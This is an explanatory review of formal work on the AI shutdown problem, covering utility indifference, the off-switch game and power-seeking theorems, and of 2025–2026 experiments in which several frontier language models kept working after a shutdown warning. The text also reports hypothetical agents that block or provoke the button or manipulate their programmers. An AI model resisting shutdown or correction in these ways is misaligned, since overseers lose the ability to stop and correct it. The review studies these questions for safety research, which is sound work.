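# From agent-incentive theory (2018–2022) to later work on AI shutdown and corrigibility: what was inherited, rederived or overlooked

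## The shutdown problem and its first formal answers

The shutdown problem is to design a capable artificial agent that shuts down when people ask it to, does not try to prevent or cause the request, and otherwise pursues its goal well. In this literature, an agent is any system that picks actions to reach a goal, such as a game-playing program, a warehouse robot, or a language model working through a list of tasks. The difficulty arises only when an agent is capable enough to interfere with its own shutdown, since almost any goal is easier to reach by staying on.

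Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, wrote a formal proposal on the shutdown problem in 2010, and three papers from 2015 and 2016 gave the problem the mathematical form it still has. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers added theorems about when agents seek power and which parts of their surroundings they have an incentive to control. A second wave of work began in 2023, with new theorems, new agent designs, and experiments on language models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) divides the current literature into a "risk strand" of arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because it is difficult to shut down, and an "alignment strand" of attempts to build agents that accept shutdown.

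To see what researchers in these two strands took from the earlier theory when they returned to shutdown, we need to state the early results exactly, including their premises, because two theorems about shutdown can sound alike but assume quite different agents.

### Utilities, rewards and Markov decision processes

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 has expected utility 6 − 4 = 2. The classical rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

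A reward function scores single steps instead of whole outcomes. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, and is usually defined as part of a Markov decision process. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives the standard definition of such a process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1), and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, so distant rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward. That total is itself a utility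 function over histories, so results about reward functions often apply to utility functions, and vice versa.

In even the smallest such model, the optimal policy resists shutdown. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step while it runs and 0 once it is off, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Running forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and being off is worth 0. If the robot expects someone to switch it off immediately, its optimal policy would give up any amount of reward below 10 to disable the switch. This incentive comes entirely from the reward that shutdown would cut off, since the reward function has no term for survival.

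### The desiderata of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set the terms for most of what followed. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break (or at least reports the breakage), and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems or modifies itself. Shutdown is the miniature case they chose to formalise. Programmers have a button, and the task is to find a utility function *U* that meets five conditions:

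1. *U* gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. *U* gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. *U* gives it an incentive to construct subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises its normal utility function, *U*<sub>N</sub>.

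Soares and colleagues include the third condition because an agent that gains from shutdown but cannot reach the button has a reason to do harm until the programmers press it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, leaves successor agents out of the definition. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. A later proof that some agent "solves the shutdown problem" may therefore cover fewer conditions than the list above.

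Soares and colleagues treat *U*<sub>N</sub>, the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals, as possibly wrong. They also considered two quick fixes and rejected both. One is to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent that still had the underlying incentive would then look for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. In their counterexample, an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be, would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

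### Utility indifference

The method Soares and colleagues examined most closely goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagines a powerful AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. The threat fails if the AI can seize the detonator or the person. So Armstrong changes the AI's utility function until it values the explosion and its absence equally, and the AI then gains nothing by seizing the detonator. The method is attractive because it requires only access to the utility function and equalising two expectations, not an understanding of the AI's goals. Armstrong's trigger was a random event with a fixed probability, ideally a quantum measurement. Soares and colleagues adapted a later version of the technique to a button whose chance of being pressed depends on what the agent does.

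Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action *a*₁. It then makes an observation *o*, which reveals whether the programmers have pressed the button. Finally it takes a second action *a*₂. Besides *U*<sub>N</sub> there is a shutdown utility *U*<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down. Utility indifference joins them:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if someone presses it}\end{cases}$$

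$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1]$$

The correction term *f* equals the utility the agent would have expected had nobody pressed the button, minus the utility it expects from shutdown.

A small example shows what the correction term does. Suppose leaving the button alone is worth 10 by *U*<sub>N</sub> if no press comes. The agent can also use some effort to block the button, or the same effort to provoke the programmers into pressing it; either leaves 9. The last three columns give each action's expected utility when shutting down after a press is worth 0, when it is worth 20, and when the correction term is in place.

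| First action | Value if no press | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 20 | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 15 | **10** |
| Block it | 9 | 0.1 | **8.1** | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **18.9** | 9 |

An agent gives up utility to block the button if shutdown is worth too little, and to have it pressed if shutdown is worth too much. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. When shutdown is worth 0, the correction for leaving the button alone is *f* = 10 − 0 = 10, and the total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10. The other two actions have *f* = 9 and a total of 9. The total no longer depends on the chance of a press, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. If shutdown were worth 20, the correction would be a penalty (−10 for the first action, −11 for the others), and the last column would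 be the same.

In this example, a fixed reward of 10 for shutting down would also have worked, but only until the agent's prospects changed. Soares and colleagues give the case of an agent that is initially indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now has more to lose from shutdown than the fixed reward makes up for. This is why the correction tracks the agent's expectations for each action.

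The agent still obeys the button because *f* does not depend on *a*₂. Since *f* adds the same amount to the value of every final action, after a press the agent takes the action that *U*<sub>S</sub> ranks highest. Nalisnick's lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, describe the agent as indifferent to shutdown when it makes its first decision but not when it makes its second. Before a press, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises *U*<sub>N</sub> and believes the button will not be pressed. Soares and colleagues listed failures of the method in the same paper. The agent will give up nothing to keep the systems it builds responsive to shutdown, and it will accept bad bets if it can arrange for the button to be pressed when it loses.

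### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considered this question for agents that are still learning. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the reward for going outside, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A learning agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy converges to the one that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property because it updates its estimates using the best next action available, whatever action the human forces on it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, learns from the next action actually taken and needs a small change to gain the property.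 The proofs assume a finite Markov decision process in which every state stays reachable, and a chance of interruption that rises towards 1 slowly enough for exploration to continue. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) classes the method as a variant of utility indifference for sequential decisions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the guarantee as specific to certain algorithms and true only in the limit, which matches the theorems.

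### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed the assumption about the agent's goal. Its robot has the human's own utility as its objective but is unsure what that utility is, whereas the agent in the 2015 work maximises a given utility function that may be wrong.

The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, which gives her utility *U*<sub>a</sub>. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows the action, for *U*<sub>a</sub>, or switches the robot off, for 0. The human is rational and knows *U*<sub>a</sub>, so she allows the action exactly when *U*<sub>a</sub> is not negative.

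The action from before is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting at once, which equals the expected harm that the human's veto prevents (0.4 × 10).

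The general argument is hardly longer. Whatever the true value *u* of the action, waiting yields the larger of *u* and 0. Acting yields *u*, and switching off yields 0. Waiting therefore does at least as well in every case taken separately, and so it does at least as well on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0)$$

The inequality is strict whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the inequality is an application of the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the information comes from the human's choice.

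The robot gains by waiting only if the human's decision to press the switch is informative about the action's value. If a coin flip replaced the human and stopped the robot half the time regardless, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, less than the 2 expected from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference results of 2015, where the press likewise gives the agent no information about whether its goal is right. The gain from waiting depends just as much on the robot's uncertainty. A robot certain that the action is worth +10 gains nothing by asking a human who never errs and loses by asking one who might. The effect does not arise in ordinary reinforcement learning, because an agent in a Markov decision process that cannot learn more about its reward function behaves as if it were certain of the average reward function.

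Utility indifference removes a reason to interfere with the button, while the off-switch game gives the robot a reason to leave it working. The off-switch game requires a stronger assumption, however. As Hudson notes, the robot must already be trying to maximise the human's utility. Later work found further limits when the human makes mistakes or lacks information.

### Used, generalised, rederived, overlooked

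A later work can stand in four relations to results like these, and each calls for its own evidence.

A paper has *used* an earlier result if its argument depends on that result. The evidence is a step in the paper's proof, design or experiment that would fail without the result. Soares and colleagues used Armstrong's technique in this sense, because their correction term depends on it.

A later work has *generalised* a result if it proves a wider version and says so. Thornley states in a footnote that the 2015 theorems concern agents representable as maximisers of expected utility, and that the newer theorems cover a wider class. Such a claim still needs checking, by comparing the premises and conclusions of both works to see whether the newer theorem covers the older case.

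Later work has *rederived* a result if it reaches the same result without drawing on the earlier work. Identifying a rederivation depends mainly on comparing premises and conclusions, because a change of vocabulary can hide an identical theorem. The later work's text and full reference list then show whether the researchers knew of the earlier proof and used it. The inequality proved by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would have been a candidate for this label if they had not mentioned the value of information.

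A paper has *overlooked* a result if neither its text nor its reference list brings the result in, and the result would have altered or weakened the paper's claim. A paper can cite a work and still overlook part of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite *Corrigibility* and discuss its treatment of indifference, but they do not address its objection to uncertain utility functions, the case of the drugged humans. They do name misspecified models as a subject for future work.

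A citation alone is weak evidence of inheritance. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 9,380 researchers who had published papers in 2015, across many academic fields, about how far particular references had influenced their research choices. Of 17,154 references, 54% had minor or very minor influence, which at most meant something like an added sentence in the discussion. The estimated chance that a reference had major influence rose from 6.2% for a work with a single citation to 20.6% for one with 10,000, which is still too low to establish influence in a particular case. The survey did not single out AI safety, so it gives only a base rate.

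The same caution applies to current experiments. The reference list of *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning records of agents' behaviour into shutdown tests, includes work by Soares and colleagues, a power-seeking theorem and several papers by Thornley. The list shows that the experimenters knew the theory, but readers have to check the text to see whether any theorem shaped the test. Reference lists have also become less reliable. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 that cite at least one work that does not exist. Most of those papers were from 2025.

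A missing citation is also weak evidence that a later result is a rederivation. Nalisnick's slides derive both the correction term and the value of waiting step by step, so a student could learn the two results without opening the 2015 and 2016 papers. A later result therefore counts as a rederivation only if its proof does not use the earlier one.

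## What the power-seeking theorems prove about shutdown

The robot in the earlier example resisted shutdown because its reward function gave reward only while it was running. An agent whose reward function gave more reward for being off would switch itself off. Any general claim about whether capable agents resist shutdown therefore depends on which kind of reward function is more common. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal account of this, showing that in many environments avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021, so later works usually date it to that year. Most later power-seeking theorems build on its model.

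### POWER and permuted rewards

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A reward function stands for a goal, so they measure the power of a state *s* by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

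Here *R* is a reward function drawn from a probability distribution 𝒟, and *V*\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that the optimal policy for *R* collects from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent receives the reward of its present state whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

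Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can't leave has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to any of three other states and stay there has a POWER of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws. An action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

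These values depend on the distribution 𝒟. If 𝒟 puts all its weight on a reward function that rewards only being off, the shutdown state has the highest POWER of all. To get a claim that holds for any starting distribution, Turner and colleagues permute the rewards, keeping the same list of numbers but changing which state gets which. A reward function's orbit is the set of all its permutations. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations make it strictly true as make it strictly false. This count gives every permutation the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others.

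### A shutdown state against three places to stay

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. One is shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to three states, A, B and C, and the agent can stay in whichever it prefers. The four states give rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 per step, in some order, and the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, which is the limiting case γ = 1. The rewards can be assigned to the states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

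| Reward for shutdown | Best reward among A, B and C | Number of permutations | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | Shut down |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Stay on |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | Stay on |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | Stay on |

Shutdown is optimal in 6 of the 24 permutations, or one quarter. Any four different rewards would give the same share, because each state receives the highest reward equally often. With *n* places to stay besides shutdown, the share is 1/(*n* + 1).

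Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result than this count in their corollary for such cases. It guarantees that the agent ends up somewhere other than shutdown under at least as many permutations as it ends up in shutdown. If the agent has at least two other places to stay, the reverse statement is false. Because shutdown is a terminal state with no exit, an agent that ends up elsewhere must never enter it.

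The discount factor matters because the benefits of staying on may come late. Suppose the agent has to spend one step in a corridor before it reaches A, B or C. The rewards 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the five states (shutdown, the corridor, A, B and C) in 120 ways. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next step, so shutdown is optimal whenever its reward is higher than the corridor's, which is true in 60 cases (50%). With γ = 0.5 the number falls to 36 (30%), and with γ = 0.9 to 30 (25%), because a more patient agent will accept a low reward in the corridor to reach a higher one later. Thornley later proved a theorem about patience from different premises. Turner and colleagues also have a result that holds for every discount factor, but it requires the larger set of futures to contain an exact step-for-step copy of the smaller set, and a corridor is enough to break that symmetry.

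An action that leads to higher POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one example environment, one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first route is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a longer way to two of the three final states it can reach. A high POWER score alone therefore would not establish the claim about shutdown, which depends on the theorem about optimal policies.

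The agent in these theorems has a fixed reward function and maximises it perfectly, so a person's attempt to shut it down gives it no information about what it should maximise. The result is therefore compatible with the off-switch game, where the robot waits for that information. Turner and colleagues also warn that real tasks are often partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal.

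### From optimal to retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement of optimality. Let A and B now be two sets of outcomes, such as "shut down" and "settle somewhere in the region", and let θ be a setting of the decision procedure's parameters, for instance a reward function. The procedure favours B under θ if it is more likely to produce an outcome in B than one in A. It is retargetable from A to B by *n* permutations if three conditions hold:

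1. Whenever the procedure favours A under some θ, each of the *n* permutations turns θ into a setting under which it favours B.
2. The permuted settings all belong to the range of settings under consideration.
3. No two different permutations ever produce the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

The theorem then states that every orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. The proof is by counting, since each A-favouring setting has *n* B-favouring partners and no two A-favouring settings share a partner. In the example with four rewards, the shutdown reward can be swapped with the reward of any of the three other states, so *n* = 3 and at least three quarters of the permutations favour staying on. The older definition of "most" is the special case *n* = 1, so Turner and Tadepalli generalise the 2021 result in the sense set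 out earlier.

Many procedures that optimise nothing meet the conditions. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man, where going left means death by a ghost and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. A player that picks one of the three outcomes at random is retargetable. A player that reads a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only on a 1 is also retargetable. A "stubborn" player that always goes to the ghost is not retargetable, because no change of parameters alters its choice. The theorem can also cover a whole training process, which takes in a reward function and yields trained policies with various probabilities. Researchers can therefore reason about training runs whose results nobody can compute in advance, and Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is notoriously hard for AI.

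The random player also shows a drawback of such generality. It has no goals and gains nothing by surviving, but it survives two times out of three because two of the three outcomes involve survival. The theorem is about how many settings lead to each outcome, and concluding that an agent would work to stay on takes further argument. Applying the theorem to a real training method also requires showing that the method is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable methods will be more retargetable, since a useful general agent is one people can direct to many different tasks.

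### Goals that fit the training

Developers choose rewards with care, and training is supposed to rule out most bad goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the result still holds under these conditions. Their five-step argument uses the retargetability theorem.

1. Divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in the visited states is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit, and when experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.
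2. Put the trained agent in a new, unvisited state. One action leads to a terminal shutdown state, also unvisited. The other actions lead to further states, none of which occurred in training.
3. Take any compatible goal for which shutdown is optimal here, and pick a recurrent state, meaning one to which some policy is certain to keep returning. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for the recurrent state. If the agent is patient enough, shutdown is no longer optimal.
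4. The swap changes rewards only in unvisited states, so the new goal still fits the training.
5. If *n* recurrent states allow such a swap, the retargetability theorem applies with *n* permutations. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The third step works because the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the reward of a recurrent state repeatedly. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can move directly to any of three states and stay there. As in the robot example, staying for ever is worth 10 times the reward for one step. If the reward is 100 for shutdown and 6, 3 and 1 for the other states, the best alternative to shutdown is worth 60, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the rewards of 100 and 6 makes shutdown worth 6 and staying on worth 1,000. The reward for shutdown can be swapped with that of any of the three states, so at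 least three quarters of the goals in the orbit make the agent avoid shutdown.

The three-quarters share of permutations that favour staying on is a minimum. With the earlier rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1, no permutation makes shutdown optimal, because even a reward of 10 for shutting down is less than the 60 available from staying in the state that pays 6. Turner and colleagues let the shutdown state pay its reward at every step, which made shutdown optimal in one quarter of permutations. Paying it only once biases the model towards staying on before any assumption is made about the agent's goals.

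### Testing the premises

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them. Some are technical but still affect the answer, such as the requirement that rewards not be negative. If shutdown gives a reward of −2 once and a recurrent state gives −3 per step, shutdown is still the better option after the two rewards are swapped. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) mentions an agent from earlier work whose rewards are negative everywhere except in a "death" state worth 0, and which seeks to shut down immediately.

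The agent must also be patient enough that the recurrent state is worth more than its one-step reward. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent reaches after ten steps and never leaves is worth 3.9 times its reward, so the swap works. A state thirty steps away is worth only 0.47 times its reward, so it isn't counted.

The fourth step relies on the unstated condition that no choice made in training depended on rewards in the unvisited states. Suppose that in training the agent passed up an action leading towards those states. If a swap puts a high reward on one of them, that action may become the better one, and the new goal no longer fits the agent's behaviour in training.

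Turner came to treat with caution the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. In the abstract of a thesis submitted in June 2022, Turner (2022) concluded from the theorems that an agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from the same year, Turner argued that capable reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce policies best understood as optimising reward. Turner and Tadepalli also note in a footnote to their paper that reward adjusts the network during training, but nothing ensures that the trained network will pursue reward in situations unlike its training. Turner later said that the 2021 paper very strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target, and that the 2022 paper does so less strongly.

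This leaves the proofs valid but blocks the inference from "optimal for most reward functions" to "likely after training". The best reply is that the later theorems do not assume the agent pursues its training reward. Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from it, and retargetability requires only that the procedure's choices change in the right way when its inputs do. Turner also still considers the 2022 results informative about systems that decide by outcomes, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. Whether trained networks decide this way in new situations is an empirical question.

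The most disputed assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad calls this implausible and gives the example of someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They will walk away because they have learned about theft in general, and the many bad things they could do with the snake barely change the odds of that. Thorstad argues that current models also learn general features such as theft and danger and apply them to unfamiliar cases, so an agent that had learned to honour shutdown requests would probably honour one in a new state. "Equally likely" also has no single obvious mathematical meaning when there are infinitely many possible reward functions.

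One reply is that the conclusion does not need a goal and its swapped versions to be exactly equally likely. Suppose training makes every goal that favours shutdown *k* times as likely as each of its *n* swapped versions. The probability of shutdown can then be as high as *k*/(*k* + *n*). With three swaps, *k* = 3 allows even odds and *k* = 27 allows 90%. With a thousand swaps, even odds need *k* = 1,000. Even a *k* this large may be achievable, because Thorstad argues that learning a general rule counts against all the bad alternatives at once, however many there are. The outcome then depends on whether training has taught the agent something about shutdown that carries over to new situations. CoinRun shows that training can leave a goal undetermined, though in a small agent playing a simple game. Thorstad accepts that including plenty of shutdown requests in training might improve safety.

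Finally, the new situation has to be far from training. Gunter and colleagues, including Krakovna, get a more reassuring result for small changes. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches a set of safe shutdown states in fewer than *N* steps on average. In any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal then does so in fewer than *N* + 1 steps, provided it does not "play dead". An agent plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but has an exit, and adding such a state can destroy the guarantee however small the change is. For models that need not optimise any reward, such as language models, Gunter and colleagues bound how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as inputs drift from those used in testing. Their definition of safety is lenient, as it lets an agent resist for a while if it shuts down later. The two papers are still compatible,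 because acceptance of shutdown can be stable near the training environment and unsupported far from it.

### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects to using the theorems to argue for existential risk. That argument needs what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many kinds of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they prove only that such agents tend to keep options open. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. Thorstad adds that shutdown avoidance comes late in the argument, as a reply to the objection that people could simply turn off an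 agent already bent on disempowering them.

Thorstad is right about the gap, and Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But the narrower result matters for the shutdown problem even without the larger one. People may need to stop an agent whose goals are faulty in some ordinary way, and that agent could be hard to stop even if it does not seek control over humanity.

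Thorstad's "Dreamland" objection is more damaging to the claim about shutdown. It replaces the single shutdown state with a closed network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine places to stay and the rest of the world has three, the same counting argument makes Dreamland optimal for 9 of every 12 permutations. Either developers can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same and value them alike. But if the agent ignores how many states Dreamland has, then shutdown being only one state is no longer good evidence that the agent will avoid it.

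The second option seems better for a defender of the theorems, who can then restrict the permutations to outcomes that an agent with a realistic goal would distinguish. An agent that cares about diamonds gives every sheep-counting state the same reward, while different actions in the outside world still lead to different numbers of diamonds. The restriction preserves the conclusion for many goals about the world. But the defender can no longer claim to know nothing about the agent's goals, because someone has to decide which differences between outcomes matter to the agent.

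### Would random goals favour survival?

These objections mostly concern the step from random goals to real ones. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals but disputes what follows from it. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are set by assigning random numbers to possible worlds. Sia's choices are no more likely than not to promote its own survival, and the same goes for acquiring resources, cognitive enhancement and technological innovation. However, Sia still tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and give it more choices later.

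Gallow's case rests partly on a distinction between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help many people with their plans, but few try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. The worked example above leaves out drawbacks of this kind, since the agent at the fork can stay on without giving anything up. The example also treats shutdown as one state with one reward, whereas Sia's desires cover whole worlds, and two worlds in which Sia is off can differ in everything that happens afterwards. The tendency towards more choices is close to what Turner and colleagues prove, so much of the disagreement is about whether staying on gives an agent more choices, and what the agent must give up to stay on.

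In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes up this question for agents that face a finite series of choices and maximise expected utility. Tarsney names Turner and colleagues as the closest precedent and uses the same idea of permuting values over outcomes. The two sets of results overlap, but neither contains the other. Tarsney allows any utility function over final outcomes but only finite decision trees, while Turner and colleagues study endless processes with a reward at each state.

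In this framework, an agent's position is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it can bring about. Its utility function is random in the weak sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. Tarsney compares positions in four ways.

| Position X gives more power than Y if … | A random agent choosing between them |
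|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose X |
| X extends the lotteries of Y in every direction | almost certainly chooses X |
| X offers more than Y once one relabels the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X extends Y in every direction once one relabels the outcomes | is more likely to choose X |

An agent that is off gets a single lottery. Survival usually meets the strongest of these conditions if we assume that an agent that is on could get the same lottery by doing nothing, because staying on then offers everything that shutdown does and more. This is the best reply to Gallow on survival, but it depends on that assumption, which is an idealisation. People may treat an idle but running system differently from one they have turned off, for instance by delaying its replacement, and an agent that cared about the replacement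 could then have a reason to shut down.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome expects a utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants one outcome and finds the rest worthless expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, and we can't determine that without knowing something about its goals.

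The theory predicts more when an agent is close to gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would want that power, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney expects the theorems to predict relatively little about behaviour in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest have limited control and seeking more is risky. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

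The same framework also covers cases where avoiding shutdown is risky. If staying on extends an agent's options in every direction, any agent that cares about something will accept some risk of a bad outcome to avoid shutdown, provided the risk is small enough. How large a risk it would accept depends on its goals, and Tarsney leaves those probabilities to future work.

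## How studies of shutdown resistance use the power-seeking theorems

The power-seeking theorems give a minimum share of reward functions, within some range, for which staying on is optimal. Experiments on language models instead measure how often a model stops when researchers interrupt its task. A theorem could motivate such an experiment, supply a testable prediction, or explain the results afterwards. In the main experiments of 2025 and 2026, the theorems serve almost entirely as motivation. The designs would be the same without them, and many of the results can be explained without them.

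### A script that ends the task midway

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of Palisade Research, ran the best-known of these experiments and published it in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. As Thorstad describes the design, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to receive each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would start a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

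Schlatter and colleagues then added a line to the user's prompt telling models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda had rebuilt an early version of the test in July 2025 and reported the results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. In their version, the model must keep requesting problems until it receives the message "Done" and then submit all its answers, so a shutdown midway stops it from finishing. They counted a model as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately, so a model that first tried to save its answers failed. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each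 condition.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The shutdown warning arrives midway, with no earlier mention of shutdown | 7% |
| The user says beforehand that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The user also gives shutdown priority over all other instructions and tells the model to keep using the command | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
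| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival drive. The threat of being wiped made no difference, and the model complied once the task was over, even without the clarified instructions. The clarified instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

But the third row combines two changes. The new instructions gave shutdown priority and also told the model to keep using the command, because in some runs it had stopped acting altogether, treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown. Thorstad credits the improvement to the second change alone, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Thorstad also says that mentioning the coming replacement helped secure compliance by giving a reason for the request. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had added the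 replacement to raise the stakes, and it could not have increased compliance, which was already at 100%.

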